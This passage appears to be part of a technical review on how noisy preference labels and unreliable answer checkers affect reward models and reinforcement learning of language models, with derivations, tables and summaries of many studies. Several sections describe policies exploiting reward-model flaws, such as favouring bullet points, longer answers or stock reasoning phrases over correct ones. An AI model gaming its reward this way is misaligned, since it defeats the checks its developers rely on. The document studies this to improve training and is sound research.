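Longer training could make noise more harmful because repeated passes over the data let a model memorize individual wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF for two passes, while Afsharrad and colleagues used five in their noise experiments. Shen and colleagues do not report how many they used. The five-pass model showed no sign of memorization, since its accuracy on its training labels fell as the noise increased. None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so the cause of the unusually large Skywork loss remains uncertain.

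### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A small drop in a reward model's accuracy can accompany a large drop in policy quality. Zhang and colleagues found that flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 8 points on held-out pairs and 2 points on RewardBench. In their reinforcement learning experiments, which used the same dataset, a policy trained with a clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3% on helpfulness prompts, while one trained with a reward model that had 30% of its labels flipped had a win rate of 48.7%.

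A large improvement in a reward model can lead to only a small improvement in the policy trained with it. Pan and colleagues developed a method that ignores suspicious labels and tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF data with added noise. The method cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. But a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with the method improved only from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests.

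Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to give long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. For all three qualities, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy. They attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

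This is weak evidence that noisy labels help. Chen, Zhu and colleagues varied accuracy by stopping reward-model training at different points, not by adding label noise. They also relied solely on three other reward models to identify the best policies, and those models were right on 70% to 78% of test pairs. The most accurate reward models used to train the policies reached 69% to 77%, so the evaluating models were hardly better.

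### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more general reason why accuracy might not predict policy quality. Standard reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. If the responses the policy commonly writes all receive nearly the same reward, every update is small, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

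Their measure of this spread is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt. The average runs over responses the current policy would write, so variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

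Cutting the variance to an eighth thus doubles the minimum time. To rule out learning that starts slowly and then accelerates, the proof shows that when variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

A second theorem, for a simplified policy, shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it scores every response the policy is likely to write nearly equally. It also shows that a reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong can produce fast improvement if it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

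Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on labels from the existing model and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. The other five ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

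Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the data. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and a simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the experiment compared only six reward models, and the researchers designed one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

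The advantage of high variance is also temporary. In long training runs, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on an imperfect reward model than when it was trained on the true reward, and it could fall as the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer a developer trains.

### Does label noise reduce reward variance?

For small reward differences, a flip rate of 20% multiplies each difference by 0.6 and the variance by 0.36. By the formula above, this raises the minimum training time by about 41%. Here noise slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, even without a KL penalty.

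However, developers often rescale rewards before using them, and Razin and colleagues did so in their experiments to compare reward models fairly. Rescaling, like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, cancels uniform shrinkage and leaves only the extra compression of large differences.

Noise can also increase the variance of rescaled rewards. With limited data, flipped labels spread the rewards out by pushing some scores up and others down, and rescaling enlarges these accidental differences along with the real ones. Such a reward model would change the policy quickly, but not reliably towards better responses. Razin and colleagues found both high variance and low accuracy in a public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, although they did not trace this to label noise. It had the highest variance for every starting policy they tried and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but no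 correspondingly large increase in the true reward.

How much these effects matter depends on how a developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, and shrinking the scores without changing their order has no effect.

### How well do reward benchmarks predict training results?

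Recent work confirms that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different training outcomes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a justification before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The measured reward rose steadily when either model was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. However, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

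One possible reason is that a reward model can pass an accuracy test while relying on a feature that a policy can exploit. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether reward models' correct choices had sound justifications. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound justifications, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. This compares only two reward models, and Gemini also wrote the reference justifications.

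*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with RewardBench. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended conversation. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

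*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences. It ranked reward models on three benchmarks and compared each ranking with that of the policies trained using those models and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All three values are multiples of 1/35, which is what a ranking of six models produces, and with so few models even the highest correlation could easily be due to chance.

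One way to improve these tests is to count only the mistakes that are likely to affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a "harm-aware" accuracy based on the policy's average reward. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the reward model gives a good response 0.3 and a bad one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but training wouldn't make either response more likely, because both score below average. If the bad response scored 0.9 instead, training would make it more likely. Mistakes about responses that the policy almost never writes also do little harm. The new measure usually predicts policy results better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation can still be weak. It also has to be calculated for a particular policy, and a mistake that is harmless at the start of training can become harmful once the policy starts producing the response.

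## Can noisy oversight push a model further from its starting point?

The argument that noise keeps a model near its starting point relies on unlimited labels, so that random mistakes average out and only shrink the reward differences. In real, finite datasets, some mistakes don't average out, so the reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. A policy that maximizes reward then moves towards the overrated responses, which can take it further from its starting point than accurate labels would. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that strong optimization can shift a policy into regions where the reward model is poorly constrained.

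### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer uses best-of-N sampling and all N responses to a prompt are equally good, but each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The winner's error will be positive on average, because the response with the largest error wins. Decision analysts use the term "optimizer's curse" for this tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worse than its estimate suggests.

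| Responses compared (N) | Average error of the top-scored response | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 5.91 |

The last column is log N − (N − 1)/N, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses to measure how far best-of-N sampling moves a policy. An accurate reward model would score these responses the same, and choosing among them at random would leave the policy where it started, so all the movement in the table comes from scoring errors.

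A KL penalty with coefficient β reduces the drift caused by noisy scores but doesn't prevent it. If the policy can write a practically unlimited number of equally good responses, and the score errors have standard deviation s, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the starting model. With s = 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 when β = 0.5 and 12.5 when β = 0.1.

Flipped labels shrink the score gap between better and worse responses, so these errors more often put a worse response on top. Suppose one response is 1 point better than each of 16 others. With accurate labels and the same score errors, it gets the top score about 58% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, its lead shrinks to 0.57 points and it gets the top score only about 29% of the time, even if the errors are no larger.

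Choosing among equally good responses moves the model away from its starting point without making it better or worse. True quality falls when the reward model overrates responses that are worse than average. This is more likely far from the training data, where the reward model had few comparisons to learn from and makes larger errors. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and a typical score error of 0.3. The other 10 are strange, with a quality of −1 and a typical error of 1.5. On average, the best ordinary response scores about 0.97 and the best strange one about 1.31. Best-of-1,000 sampling would therefore pick a strange response more often than not. Best-of-4 sampling would almost never pick one, because the four samples would rarely include any strange responses. So overoptimization may not appear until a developer has optimized quite hard.

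### When do errors outweigh shrinkage?

Random label flips have two opposing effects on the spread of the reward model's scores. They shrink the part that reflects real quality, and they can add error. Suppose true quality varies across the starting policy's responses with variance τ², and score errors are independent of quality and have variance s². If both follow a normal distribution and quality differences are small, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has

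KL from the start = [(1 − 2ε)²τ² + s²] / (2β²)

gain in true quality = (1 − 2ε)τ² / β,

where ε is the flip rate. For example, with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.5:

| Labels | Score error (s) | KL from the start | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 20% flipped | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20% flipped | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

In the second row, noise only shrinks the signal, and the policy stays closer to its starting point, as the simple theory predicts. In the third row, noise also makes the errors larger, so the policy moves further than it would with accurate labels but gains less. The break-even point here is a score error of about 0.45.

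Label flips add little error when the two options in a pair are close, because those labels are already nearly random. They add more when one option is clearly better, because accurate labels would nearly all agree and flips make some of them contradict the rest.

Coste and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the errors grow. They trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and measured how much their scores for the policy's responses differed. At the start, the scores differed much more with 25% of the labels flipped than with none. When they trained a policy on the average of the five scores, the variance between the models' scores grew by about 2.5 times as the policy moved away from its starting point. This may understate the error, because all five models learned from the same flipped labels and could share mistakes.

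### Policies that moved further

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models with 3 billion parameters, one on the original labels and one with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then used each to train a policy with PPO. The policy trained on the noisy reward model reached a greater KL divergence from the reference policy during training. The researchers also scored both policies with a separate public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, as a proxy for human judgment. On that measure, the policy trained on the noisy reward model declined late in training, while the other kept improving.

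The win rates mentioned earlier, 48.7% with the noisy reward model and 74.3% with the clean one, add up to more than 100%, so they can't come from comparing the two policies directly. Zhang and colleagues normally ask GPT-4 to compare a policy's responses with the reference answers from supervised fine-tuning. If they did the same here, the noisy policy moved further from its starting point but wrote answers no better than those references.

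Zhang and colleagues give a KL penalty of 0.05 per token for their PPO experiments in general but don't restate it for this one. If it applied to both policies, the penalty was not enough to keep the noisy one closer to the starting point. Larger score errors are a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out others, because they report neither the spread of the two reward models' scores nor any repeated runs.

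Training on less data can be better if the omitted labels are unreliable. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the half of the preference pairs that the reward model had fitted best. The policy trained on the resulting reward model won 40.7% of its helpfulness comparisons and lost 21.6%. With the full dataset, the policy won 32.0% and lost 25.0%.

In an older study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found similar instability with naturally occurring label errors. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the models' judgments of each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favored the response the rater had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the label on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs where the models disagreed with it most strongly.

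They then trained policies with no KL penalty. With a standard reward model, KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training. With three reward models trained with the suspicious labels reversed or softened, it rose steadily. Adding a margin to the training loss, so that clearer preferences produced larger score gaps, removed the instability only when they also reversed the suspicious labels.

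However, the raters' apparent mistakes probably followed a pattern. The standard reward model predicted the original validation labels better than the corrected models did, even though GPT-4's labels suggested that many of the originals were wrong, and no model can predict random flips in data it hasn't seen. The reward models also had different score ranges, which could partly explain why the policies moved at different speeds.

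### More harm at the same distance

Researchers who study overoptimization sometimes add label noise because it makes the problem easier to reproduce. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that replaces human raters with 13 AI annotators. To imitate human inconsistency, they reversed 25% of the labels used for training. With real human labels, optimization improved policies up to a point and then made them worse. The noisy simulator reproduced this pattern, but a single, highly consistent GPT-4 annotator did not.

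To find the cause of overoptimization, Dubois and colleagues varied the annotators and the label flips separately, using best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 responses. Without flips, more samples kept improving the results, whether the labels came from one annotator or all 13. Label flips accounted for most of the overoptimization. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which overoptimization appeared. This is partly why Dubois and colleagues chose 25% for the simulator, so the figure is not an estimate of how often people make mistakes.

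This experiment doesn't show that noise pushes a policy further. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n if no scores tie, so even a reward model that scored responses at random would move the policy just as far. Flips changed which responses the policy moved towards, so they did more harm at the same distance.

The effect also appeared when people judged policies trained with PPO. They preferred the policy trained in the noisy simulator to a baseline model 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model it started from and 50% for a policy trained on labels from the consistent GPT-4 annotator. The simulator and the GPT-4 annotator differed in more than label noise, so flipped labels may not explain the whole gap.

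Coste and colleagues had trouble observing overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with accurate labels, even when they sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, so they flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible. In their PPO experiments with this noise, eliminating overoptimization with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced the policy's performance.

Coste and colleagues either subtracted a penalty wherever the five reward models disagreed or used the lowest of the five scores. Combined with a KL penalty of only 0.01, either method prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. Averaging the scores was less reliable, because one model's large overestimate could still raise the average. Label noise alone did not make these policies conservative, so the researchers had to build caution into the objective.

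### How random mistakes become systematic

A reward model can turn random labelling mistakes into systematic errors, because once trained, it gives the same response the same score every time. A policy that finds an overrated response can keep producing it. If the reward model also relies on a misleading feature, the policy can add that feature to many other responses.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robots, in tasks such as reaching a target with an arm and feeding a person with a spoon. The reward model learned from comparisons between recorded movements, and its inputs included "distractor" features, such as joint angles, that had no effect on the true reward. Even with accurate labels, some reward models learned a reward that differed from the true one. One feeding robot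 learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head, because moving in that direction had nearly always been good in the training data.

Label noise made such failures worse. One simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it made mistakes mainly on close pairs. Fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong in the datasets where Tien and colleagues counted the errors. The reward models remained highly accurate on test comparisons, but the policies trained on them performed far worse.

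Tien and colleagues also estimated how different the situations that the policy encountered were from those in the reward model's training data:

| Task | KL, accurate labels | KL, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reaching, 7,140 comparisons | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reaching, 52,326 comparisons | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The distance measured here is how far the policy moved from the situations the reward model was trained to score, not its KL divergence from a starting policy. Noise increased this distance in three of the four cases, most in the feeding task with distractors. In the fourth, which used the larger reaching dataset, the distance fell slightly. This would fit the idea that more data reduces score errors, but in one set of experiments, more noisy data made the policy perform worse.

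Another test helps explain why accuracy did not reveal the problem. For the feeding task with distractors, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, with zero meaning equivalent. On the reward model's training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from accurate labels (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations the policies encountered, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

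### Memorizing wrong labels

The shrinkage formula assumes that the reward model averages conflicting labels, but a large network can memorize them instead. Pan and colleagues argue that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to do this, and that policies then exploit the resulting blind spots.

Memorization removes the shrinkage. Suppose a reward model memorizes every label and scores each chosen response M higher than the rejected one. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the better response leads by only 0.4M on average, but the size of every lead is still M. The average squared lead is therefore the same as with accurate labels, though only 16% of it reflects real quality and the other 84% is error. On the training data, the KL penalty is weighed against score differences as large as they would be with accurate labels.

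In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak explain why networks often learn correct labels before memorizing wrong ones. To fit opposite labels on two nearly identical inputs, a network must change its output sharply between them, which takes large changes to its weights. Fitting labels that similar inputs share takes much smaller changes. Li et al. prove that gradient descent with early stopping finds a network close to its initial weights that fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones, even when a constant fraction of labels are wrong. The network has to move much further from its initial weights to memorize the wrong labels.

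The proof is about how far a network's weights move, while a KL penalty measures how far its outputs move. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs, and a small change to the weights can sometimes change the outputs a lot. In standard RLHF, the two distances also apply to different networks. Memorization moves the reward model's weights, and the policy's outputs change only later, when the policy trains on the resulting scores. A developer could keep the reward model's weights close to their initial values by stopping its training early, and still train the policy far from its own starting point.

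In DPO, the same network memorizes the labels and produces the responses, so fitting a wrong label changes the policy directly. But the theorem does not establish how much the policy's outputs would change.

### What happens to DPO as noise increases?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how noise affects DPO. They trained T5 language models with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. A model with 11 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers added errors in three ways: flipping labels at a constant rate, making mistakes more likely on pairs with similar scores, or adding random errors to the scores. They measured how often the true reward scored the trained policy's response higher than the starting policy's.

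Each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could reduce it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. The type of noise made little difference when the overall error rate was the same. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half the time, so training was still useful.

With completely random labels (a 50% flip rate), the win rate fell below 50%. With unlimited data, such labels would shrink every reward difference to zero, so the policy would stay at its starting point and win about half the time. The lower win rate suggests that the policy moved and that the random labels made it worse, but this evidence is indirect because Gao and colleagues did not report how far the policies moved. Counting ties as losses also lowers the win rate, but two different responses rarely receive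 exactly the same score.

Gao and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty generally didn't help, and for some kinds of noise in the summarization task it made the results worse. It should have helped if noise did most of its damage by pushing the policy too far from its starting point. At moderate noise rates, the main problem may have been that the labels contained less useful information, which a penalty can't restore. The penalty itself may also have been ineffective. Gao and colleagues see their result as further evidence that KL regularization has limited power in DPO.

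Discarding pairs with similar true rewards helped when labeling mistakes were concentrated on those pairs. It didn't help when every label was equally likely to be flipped, because it left fewer labels, and they were just as likely to be wrong.

### What decides which effect dominates?

More labels reduce score errors but do not undo the shrinkage. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate removed 0.16 from the variance that reflected real quality. Suppose the flips also add 0.32 to the error variance at 10,000 labels, and that this addition halves each time the dataset doubles. The two effects then cancel at 20,000 labels. With fewer labels, the policy trained on noisy labels moves further from its starting point than one trained on accurate labels, and with more it stays closer. None of these studies measures how many labels it takes for the effects to cancel in a real reward model.

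Stopping reward-model training early should favor shrinkage, because the reward model has less time to memorize individual mistakes. Rescaling the rewards counteracts shrinkage by restoring the original spread of scores, but it doesn't remove the errors. Normalizing the advantages, as Dubois and colleagues did in their version of PPO, keeps smaller rewards from slowing the updates but doesn't change the balance between reward and KL penalty, because the penalty is already part of the reward at that point.

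The strength of optimization affects how much harm the errors do. In the formula above, β changes how far both policies move but not which moves further. But a weaker penalty, or a larger n in best-of-n sampling, lets the policy reach stranger responses, where the reward model is less reliable. Lambert notes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization even when the policy ends up the same KL distance from its starting point, though training may take more steps to get there.

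Collecting new labels during training could also limit the damage. In all the reward-model experiments above that trained language models, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed, so an overrated response remained overrated. If raters judged the policy's new responses, a random mistake about one of them would be unlikely to recur every time, and later labels could correct it. Coste and colleagues left repeated retraining of the reward model for future work.

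## What does random checker error do in reinforcement learning?

Unlike a fixed reward model, a checker with purely random errors makes new mistakes every time the policy writes a response, so a wrong answer that passes once may well fail the next time. Over many updates these mistakes tend to cancel out, leaving a weaker version of the correct signal.

### How checker errors weaken the average update

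Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and each mistake is independent of the others. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.9, and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap, called Youden's J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If a share p of the policy's answers is wrong, the mean is TPR − Jp on average. Relative to that mean, the expected rewards are

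correct answer: +Jp

wrong answer: −J(1 − p).

With a perfect checker, the average signal would be +p and −(1 − p), so random errors multiply it by J. If the checker makes both kinds of error at the same rate ε, J equals 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which flipped labels shrink a preference.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division cancels uniform shrinkage in a reward model's scores, but it doesn't cancel the shrinkage here. A noisy checker still gives only zeros and ones, so the standard deviation never falls as far as the signal does. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the average update by

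J × (standard deviation without errors) / (standard deviation with errors).

For the checker above, this factor is 0.70 when half the policy's answers are wrong, 0.47 when 90% are wrong and 0.17 when 99% are wrong. Random errors therefore slow learning most on very hard prompts, and also on very easy ones.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad and colleagues follow the share of wrong answers, p, as training proceeds. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive

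dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The term J/σ(p) is the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the policy has to produce both kinds of answer for GRPO to compare them. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's underlying score for an answer changes.

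The sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, training has no average direction.
- If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers rises towards 100%.

Even a perfect checker can't help with a prompt that the policy always gets wrong. With p = 1 the equation gives no change, because the policy never writes a correct answer for training to reinforce.

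Dividing the equation by its noise-free version, in which J = 1 and σ = √(p(1 − p)), shows how much the errors slow learning:

speed with errors / speed without errors = J × √(p(1 − p)) / σ(p).

This ratio measures speed, so it should be proportional to J, not to 1/J as the paper prints it. The time needed is proportional to 1/J. In the paper's own example, J = 0.5 and training takes roughly twice as many steps.

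Twice as many is the best case when the two error rates are equal, because the ratio is then exactly J if half the answers are wrong and smaller otherwise. With J = 0.5, the equation implies that cutting the share of wrong answers from 90% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and cutting it from 10% to 1% takes about 5.8 times as long.

False negatives slow the last stage of training. If the checker sometimes marks correct answers wrong, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so halving it requires doubling the total training time. If the checker never marks a correct answer wrong, the share falls as 1/t², and halving it requires only about 41% more training.

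Without a KL penalty, however, the policy ends up giving only correct answers for any J above zero. If it can produce several correct approaches, it concentrates on the one that was most likely at the start.

### Where a KL penalty stops the policy

A KL penalty pulls the share of wrong answers back towards its starting value, p_ref. According to Rad and colleagues, the policy settles at the share p* where this pull balances the push from the reward:

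β × [log-odds(p_ref) − log-odds(p*)] = η × (J / σ(p*)) × p*(1 − p*).

The log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)). This version leaves out a factor for how many kinds of correct and wrong answers the policy gives. The value of p* is between zero and the starting share when J is positive, equal to the starting share when J is zero, and above it when J is negative.

Suppose half the answers are wrong at the start and η/β = 10. With a perfect checker, the policy settles at about 7% wrong answers. If the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts, the policy settles at about 15% wrong answers, however long training continues.

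When the penalty is strong, the policy barely leaves its start and the distance it moves has a simple approximation:

p_ref − p* ≈ (η J / β) × [p_ref(1 − p_ref)]² / σ(p_ref).

If p_ref is one half and the two error rates are equal, σ(p_ref) is also one half at any noise level. The distance is then ηJ/(8β), so random noise, which lowers J, holds the model back exactly as a larger β would. A checker that reverses 20% of its verdicts has J = 0.6, so the policy moves 60% as far as it would with a perfect checker. Raising β by two-thirds would have the same effect. If the starting policy gets 90% of its answers wrong, the same checker lets it move only 41% as far as a perfect one would.

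El Mansouri and colleagues reach a matching conclusion for an idealized form of GRPO that fully optimizes its objective in every round. With a fixed β, any random error lowers the success rate at which the policy settles. But as long as J is above zero, the policy still does better than the one it started from.

### A single update can grow

These results describe averages over many updates. Individual updates need not shrink, and noise can create one where there should be none.

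Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong. A correct checker fails them all, so the policy doesn't change. If the checker passes one by mistake, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The mistake pushes the policy as strongly as a rare correct answer would.

A checker with a 10% false-positive rate passes at least one of eight wrong answers 57% of the time. On a prompt that the policy can't yet solve, more than half the groups of eight answers would then produce an update when none should.

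When the rewards in a group differ, GRPO scales the advantages so that their average square is 1. Noise therefore can't shrink the advantages in such a group overall, but it can assign them to the wrong responses. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes groups in which one mistaken reward dominates the advantages. The training signal shrinks only when averaged over many groups, because random mistakes push in different directions.

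### Drift when the checker is uninformative

When J = 0, correct and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the average update is zero. The policy still changes because each update relies on a small sample of responses. An answer that happens to pass becomes slightly more likely, and the next update starts from that changed policy.

Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance. The random part of each update is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of responses in a group, so quadrupling the group size halves it. Even a perfect checker leaves some randomness, because each group is a sample of the responses the policy could produce. Checker errors mainly change how large the random part is.

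Drift accumulates more slowly than a consistent push. After 100 updates, pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times the size of one push, while random pushes of the same size add up to about 10 times. A weak signal can therefore outweigh drift eventually, but drift may dominate a short training run. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls a drifting policy back. A policy trained with a useless checker can move away from its starting point, even though the equation for the average predicts no change.

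### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, 10,239 training problems and no KL penalty. They treated unit-test results as the true verdicts and reversed some of them at random. They trained for two passes over the data, or 1,410 updates, and repeated each condition five times.

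The table shows accuracy on 594 held-out problems, of which the starting model solved 12.8%. The last column is the speed the equation predicts at the start of training, relative to a perfect checker, for a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Final accuracy | Change in points | Predicted starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
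| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −7% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. Accuracy rose when J was above zero, hardly changed when J was zero, and fell when J was below zero. In the conditions with J above zero, accuracy was still rising at the end of training, so the experiment shows that noise slows learning but not whether every condition would reach the same final accuracy.

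J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. At J = 0.3, the checker that passed wrong programs produced a smaller gain than the one that failed correct ones. The predicted starting speeds explain this better than the late-training formulas that Rad and colleagues link it to, which imply the opposite because false negatives are what slow the final stage. Most of this model's programs were wrong, so false positives affected many more responses than false negatives did and added more irrelevant variation to the rewards. The starting-speed prediction is rough, since problems vary in difficulty, and it underestimates the gain at J = 0.7.

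Accuracy collapsed at J = −0.1, though the equation predicts that such a slightly misleading checker would lower it only slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written responses that exceeded the length limit, which the software automatically scored as zero. That would add a systematic error to the random ones, so this row may exaggerate the harm from random errors.

### Reversing 40% of the rewards in mathematics

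*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found much greater tolerance of reward errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. With accurate rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of the rewards reversed, it still peaked at 72.02%. J was only 0.2 in that run, so a large slowdown would not have been surprising. At a 50% flip rate, where the rewards carried no information, training collapsed.

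Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all four responses to each selected question. They argue that reversing individual rewards would be a milder test. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes an experiment by Plesner and colleagues that suggests the opposite. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the run without reversals, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

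Under GRPO, reversing the rewards of a whole group weakens training less than reversing individual rewards. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not the standard deviation, so the average update shrinks to exactly J times its original size at any level of difficulty. A group of eight wrong answers still gets eight identical rewards and therefore produces no update. Reversing individual rewards breaks such ties and weakens the signal further on hard prompts. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, so this reasoning doesn't settle the question for their setup.

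Another of their experiments makes the 72% less impressive. It rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as "first I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the responses grew too long to finish. The model therefore gained about 65 points without any information about correctness, compared with 71 points with accurate rewards. A noisy checker can look nearly as good as an accurate one on a task where most of the improvement doesn't depend on checking answers.

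Tolerance also depends on the starting model. Qwen-2.5-3B also tolerated a 40% flip rate, though it learned more slowly than the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker even with accurate rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero at a 30% flip rate. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. Drift may also have contributed. If a model gets 10% of its answers right and 30% of rewards are reversed, wrong answers pass 30% of the time and correct ones 70% of the time, so about 79% of the answers that pass are wrong. The average update still favors correct answers, but a model that produces few of them needs many updates for the errors to average out, and it may deteriorate before they do. The study provides no direct experimental support for either explanation.

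### Losses under a fixed training budget

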